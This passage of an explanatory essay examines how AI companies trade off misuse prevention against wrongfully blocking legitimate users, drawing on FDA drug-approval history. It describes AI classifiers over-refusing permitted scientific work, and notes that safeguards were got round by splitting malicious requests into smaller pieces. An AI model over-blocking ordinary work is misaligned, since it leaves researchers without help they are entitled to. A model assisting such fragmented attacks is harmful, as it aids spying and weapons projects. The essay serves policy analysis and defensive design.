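Real attackers spread their work across accounts. Anthropic found an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 organisations to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller pieces. In another case, Russian freelancers designing a swarm of attack drones used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary work. Investigators have to link such accounts to see the pattern.

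By the time a review catches an account, the attacker may already have what he needs. One user, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't stop the finished system, which ran on local computers without Claude. The group in Yemen that test-fired a rocket had also built simulation tools that worked offline. Reviewing accounts is most useful against projects that need continued help over weeks or months, and offers little protection when one answer could cause most of the harm.

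A mistaken review can also harm a user more than a mistaken block. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it examines suspicious activity, and it warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A researcher could then lose a tool she uses all day because of a few unusual requests.

Account review reduces the privacy of people who never get blocked, because the company has to keep their conversations long enough to find a pattern. In the most sensitive cases, employees have to read the conversations. The company could intrude less by storing only the flags for most accounts and keeping full conversations only after several flags, but investigators would then have less evidence about how a project began.

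### Who bears the burden?

Reading questions and answers together, combining different checks and training on examples near the boundary can all improve the classifier. When they do, more legitimate users get an answer without having to do anything. A fallback doesn't make the classifier more accurate, and it gives the user a weaker answer. Verified access gives the company better information, but users have to supply it, and those who can't are no better off. Account review uses information the company may already have, but it reduces users' privacy somewhat.

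Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 scientists five times each month, and each block wastes ten minutes. Retraining that halves the blocks would save the scientists about 417 hours a month. A verification programme that accepts 800 of them would cut the blocks by 80% and save about 667 hours a month. But if each application takes four hours, those 800 scientists would spend 3,200 hours applying, and the programme would need nearly five months to save that much time. The other 200 would still be blocked as often as before.

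If the company publishes only its block rate, then from the first month verification will look better than retraining. Falling back to a weaker model could look better still, because the company could divert every flagged request to that model, stop counting diversions as blocks and report a block rate of zero, even though its classifier was making as many mistakes as before.

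## What makes decision-makers weigh a cost they cannot see?

For decades, slow drug approval harmed patients far more than it harmed the officials responsible. That began to change in the 1980s, when people with AIDS organised, and over the next decade the FDA became much faster at approving drugs. An AI company that wanted to take wrongful blocks more seriously could learn from both the reforms and their side effects.

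### Patients who knew what they were waiting for

Grossman (2015) writes in *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century* that patients had almost no say in drug approval in the 1970s. People with AIDS were better placed than most patients to demand a say. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and some brought them home from abroad in their luggage. They also lived only three years on average after diagnosis, so many would die before a long review ended.

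On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 protesters led by ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. (ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the number at about 1,500.) According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the protesters studied a handbook of more than 40 pages on how drug approval worked and gave reporters a press kit. They held placards naming their home states so that journalists could find someone local to interview. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "Killed by FDA".

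Eight days later, the FDA issued a rule to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. Agencies seldom write a regulation in eight days, so work on this one had probably begun before the protest. The FDA had also moved quickly on AZT, the first AIDS drug, approving it in 1987 despite experts' doubts. But AIDS groups had been pressing the agency since at least 1986, and Grossman thinks it became more responsive after the protest.

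The new rule let the FDA approve a drug after mid-stage trials and consider how severe the disease was and whether patients had alternatives. This is close to the reasoning in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, in which the regulator accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat deadlier diseases.

Organised pressure makes a cost visible without showing how large it is. In the 1970s, supporters of Laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy made from apricot pits, got half the American states to legalise it. They used much the same methods as the AIDS groups, including packing hearings and sending large numbers of letters.

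Like an AIDS patient, a toxicologist whose questions get blocked knows what she is missing, but the patients who might benefit from her research don't. Her professional society could represent both by collecting cases and asking for something specific, as ACT UP did. It could, for example, publish 200 routine toxicology questions and ask each AI company to answer at least 95% of them. A company that refused would have to explain why.

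### Early access and unanswered questions

The FDA also let some patients use drugs before approval. A 1987 rule allowed seriously ill people without good alternatives to take experimental drugs that "may be effective". Under a later scheme called parallel track, patients who couldn't join a trial of the AIDS drug ddI could get it free while the trial continued. In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a rise in immune cells, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

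Harrington (1996), an activist who had campaigned for early access, describes what went wrong. About 16,000 people took ddI through parallel track, but he thinks a larger trial would have shown in six months, instead of three years, whether it worked. The first drug to receive accelerated approval was ddC. In the only solid study of ddC by itself, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC as on AZT. Its maker, Roche, promised follow-up studies but, according to Harrington, never carried them out. Once the drug was on sale, the company had much less reason to find out whether it worked.

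Harrington and his allies then asked the FDA to require better evidence for the next group of AIDS drugs. Other activists attacked them for it, but Roche doubled the size of one trial to 3,000 patients. Abbott ran a trial that the activists had designed and found that its drug halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, an ACT UP veteran recalls that the group's demand became "Access AND answers". He regrets that opponents of regulation took up only the demand for access.

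AI companies already have a separate track of this kind in their verified-access programmes, and they could also use it to test safeguards. The maker of another AIDS drug, d4T, gave it to 27,000 people through parallel track and compared two doses, and the lower one proved safer. An AI company could similarly assign verified laboratories at random to two levels of safeguards and compare how much work each group finishes. This would show how much the stricter level slows research, though probably not how much misuse it prevents, because very few verified users should be attackers.

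The history of ddC is a reason to be wary of promises to fix a classifier after launch. Once a company has released a model with a broad block on biology, it is already earning money from the users the block doesn't affect, so it has less reason to hurry to fix it. Anthropic did narrow its biology block within about two months. A company could bind itself more firmly by promising not to release its next model until it had reported on the blocks it introduced with the last one.

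### A clock and a thousand more reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, on condition that it met deadlines. The agency had to review nine in ten applications within six months if the drug offered a major advance, and within 12 months (later ten) if it didn't. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the fall at 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, but on either count the wait roughly halved. They also cite a study which found that the share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28% before the law to 50% after Congress renewed it in 1997.

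The money may have done more than the deadlines to speed up reviews. The fees helped the FDA increase its review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. That rate can't have held for the whole expansion, because 1,000 extra people would then have saved 33 months, longer than a typical approval took in 1993. But the finding suggests that a deadline without more reviewers would have achieved much less.

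The FDA could also meet a deadline without getting a drug to patients, because a review can end with a letter asking the company for more work. According to GAO, the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months to 20 between 1998 and 2001, even though the review deadline had become shorter. These letters are one possible reason.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the law gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons lost patients at most 56,000 years of life. They called this figure an "extreme upper bound" because it attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

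It may not be an upper bound, because it is based on reports sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. A study of patients in a Californian health plan implies that one of the withdrawn drugs, the painkiller Vioxx, caused about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths, somewhat more than the estimate given earlier. If each victim lost ten years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 390,000 to 620,000 years, more than the law's entire estimated benefit. But the FDA might have approved Vioxx without the law, so these figures show only that the law's net benefit is uncertain.

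### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out dangerous. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some errors and published new figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the other 226.

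Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If better records showed that four of the dangerous drugs belonged in the second group instead of the first, the rates would be about 11% and 7%. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researchers classified a few drugs, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data and showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. If still under review, a drug with a six-month deadline was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had about seven times the odds of later being withdrawn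 for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that officials rushed the final stage of review, when the FDA settles the wording of warnings and plans how to manage a drug's risks.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the link to safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected errors in the data and controlled for other differences between the drugs. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and Carpenter had a published finding to defend.

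Withdrawal rates don't settle the dispute. GAO found that companies had withdrawn 5.34% of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000, up from 1.56% of those approved in the previous four years. Comparing the eight years before and after the law gives a much smaller rise, from 3.10% to 3.47%. The FDA was probably right to object that there were too few withdrawals for the four-year comparison to mean much.

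Officials may rush even when no law sets a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, including deaths. This is another reason to think that hurry makes decisions worse, although these drugs may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't see.

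Deadlines seem to reliably make officials decide on time, but may make some of their decisions worse. An AI company that sets deadlines for relaxing its classifiers should expect the same.

### A scale for jailbreaks

AI companies are starting to measure one kind of error more carefully. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

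- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily he could find or obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level.

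Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Like the cost formula, the scale counts only added harm.

Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This rule guards against a company downplaying its own failures. It also means assessors can only correct scoring mistakes upwards, so the published levels will probably overstate the danger on average.

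Anthropic's draft has no matching scale for wrongful blocks, though the company accepts comments about its cybersecurity safeguards by email.

### What would a scale for wrongful blocks measure?

A company could adapt all four criteria to false positives. Capability gain would become how much worse the user's best remaining option is. Breadth would be the number of tasks and people affected by the same classifier fault. Ease of weaponization would become how much work it takes to recover, for example by rewording the question or applying for verified access. Discoverability would become how likely the company was to learn of the mistake without looking for it. A block that silently stops an automated pipeline deserves more attention than one that a programmer complains about within the hour.

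The levels could then describe the loss:

| Level | Loss | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The fallback model answers a school biology question equally well |
| 1 | Up to an hour | An engineer has to reword a debugging request |
| 2 | Up to a week | A failed pipeline delays a laboratory's analysis |
| 3 | Months | A vaccine project waits for verified access |
| 4 | Deaths or comparable harm | A hospital can't get help during a cyberattack |

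Suppose a company reviews 5,000 wrongful blocks and rates 4,500 at level 0, 450 at level 1, 49 at level 2 and one at level 3. If the average loss per block is one hour at level 1, 40 hours at level 2 and 1,000 hours at level 3, the total loss is 3,410 hours. The 50 most serious blocks account for 87% of it. If the company eliminated the other 4,950, it could report a 99% cut in wrongful blocks but would have removed only 13% of the harm.

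The scale would be harder to use than the one for jailbreaks. A tester can rerun a jailbreak to see what it produces, but assessors can't observe what a researcher would have done that year without the block. They would have to rely on comparisons between models and on the user's account, which the user has a reason to exaggerate. Even a rough level would give the company more information than a count in which a week's delay and a reworded question are equal.

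### Rules for people who set thresholds

The last five rules in the table are extrapolated from the history of drug approval. They don't describe any company's policy, though some companies may use similar rules internally.

| Rule | Closest parallel in drug approval | Status for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate track for verified users | Parallel track | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Severity scale for jailbreaks | None described above | Draft by Anthropic |
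| Block rates by profession | Published review times | Extrapolation |
| Review date for each wider safety margin | Review deadlines | Extrapolation |
| Appeals with a deadline | Review deadlines | Extrapolation |
| Stated cost ratio | Montazerhodjat and Lo's model | Extrapolation |
| Named person responsible for wrongful blocks | Patient representatives | Extrapolation |

**Block rates by profession** would show losses that an average hides. A company often doesn't know what its users do for a living, but it could report rates by subject, along with rates for the professionals it has verified. It would have to define these rates the same way each year. Because auditors had measured the same thing since 1993, they could show that drug approval had become faster. Anthropic's published figures use several units, so they don't allow such a comparison.

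A review date would keep a temporary safety margin from becoming permanent through neglect. The company would have to decide what happens if the date passes without a decision. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The same default would be dangerous for a classifier, because attackers could wait for the margin to expire. It would be safer to keep the margin in place but require a senior executive to renew it and publish the reason, so that delay would embarrass the company without weakening the safeguard.

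A deadline for answering appeals would help only if the company hired enough people to read them. Suppose 100 appeals arrive each day, one in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the reviewers can read 80 a day properly. If they reject the other 20 unread, they meet the deadline but wrongly reject nearly everyone in that group. If they grant them unread, they let an attacker through about every 50 days. A better rule would let reviewers move difficult cases to a slower queue and require the company to publish how long that queue is.

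The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on research by Cohen and colleagues, suggests two remedies for rushed drug approvals. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over time, or put some from busy periods in a "holding tank" for another look before they become final. An AI company could do both by giving different subjects different review dates and having another team check any threshold that the first team loosened in the last few days before the review date.

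**A stated cost ratio** would let outsiders dispute the company's judgement and help the company check its own decisions. The company might say that it treats one missed case as 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block in one field and 100 times as bad in another. In an earlier example, a stricter threshold added 225,000 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. A company that had stated a ratio of 10,000 would have to loosen that threshold or explain why it had changed its mind.

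Companies may resist this because any ratio looks bad after an attack. A reporter could write that the company had decided in advance how many blocked students a victim was worth. A company could reduce this risk by giving the ratio to an outside auditor or regulator before setting the threshold, so that someone else could confirm its reasoning.

**A named person** would speak for blocked users whenever the company changes a threshold. Grossman reports that FDA advisory committees now often include a patient representative with a vote, although he says it remains unclear how much patients influence decisions. The person at an AI company would need some power, such as the right to see the evidence for a stricter setting and to take a disagreement to the chief executive. Judging this person by the number of blocks would encourage attention to the 4,950 minor cases, so the company would do better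 to reward finding the 50 serious ones.

Any of these rules could favour whoever is best organised. The number of large disease charities in the United States grew from 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 in 2003, and drug companies funded some of them. An AI company that wanted weaker regulation could likewise sponsor a campaign on behalf of scientists whose requests had been blocked. The scientists' complaints might be justified, but outsiders would need to know who was funding the campaign.

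### What would attackers learn?

Publishing details about a classifier could help attackers, but the risk depends on which details. An attacker gains little from knowing that a classifier blocks 10% of toxicology questions or that its threshold is 0.4, because he can't see the scores of his own requests. He can already test a particular wording by submitting it. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks it blocks and allows, so it evidently considers that level of detail safe enough.

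Recall figures are more sensitive. If a company reported that it catches 99% of requests about one kind of attack and 70% about another, it would be telling attackers where to concentrate. Attackers could also infer from a sudden fall in the block rate for a narrow subject that the company had just loosened its rules there. The company could publish figures for broad categories several months late and give the full figures only to an auditor.

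An appeal system creates a different weakness. If reviewers explain each decision, an attacker can submit slightly different requests and learn which details make reviewers suspicious. The company can give people the result without the reason, but this leaves an honest researcher unsure what to change. It can also explain decisions only to verified users, but this again leaves independent researchers with less help.

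Companies may also learn to improve the numbers without helping anyone. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, complained that the agency's managers "avidly craft and meet new performance milestones" while patients saw little benefit. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a critical web page that quotes him, still credits the 1990s reforms with reducing harmful delay. Both could be partly right, since a target can improve what it measures while leaving out much of what matters.

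A company under pressure to report fewer blocks could divert more requests to a weaker model, and one under pressure to decide appeals quickly could reject them all. Publishing related figures together makes these tactics harder to hide. If the block rate falls while diversions rise by the same amount, or if reviewers decide appeals faster but grant half as many, readers can see that users may be no better off. An auditor could also send the service the same harmless professional questions every month, without warning, and check whether more of them get a useful answer.
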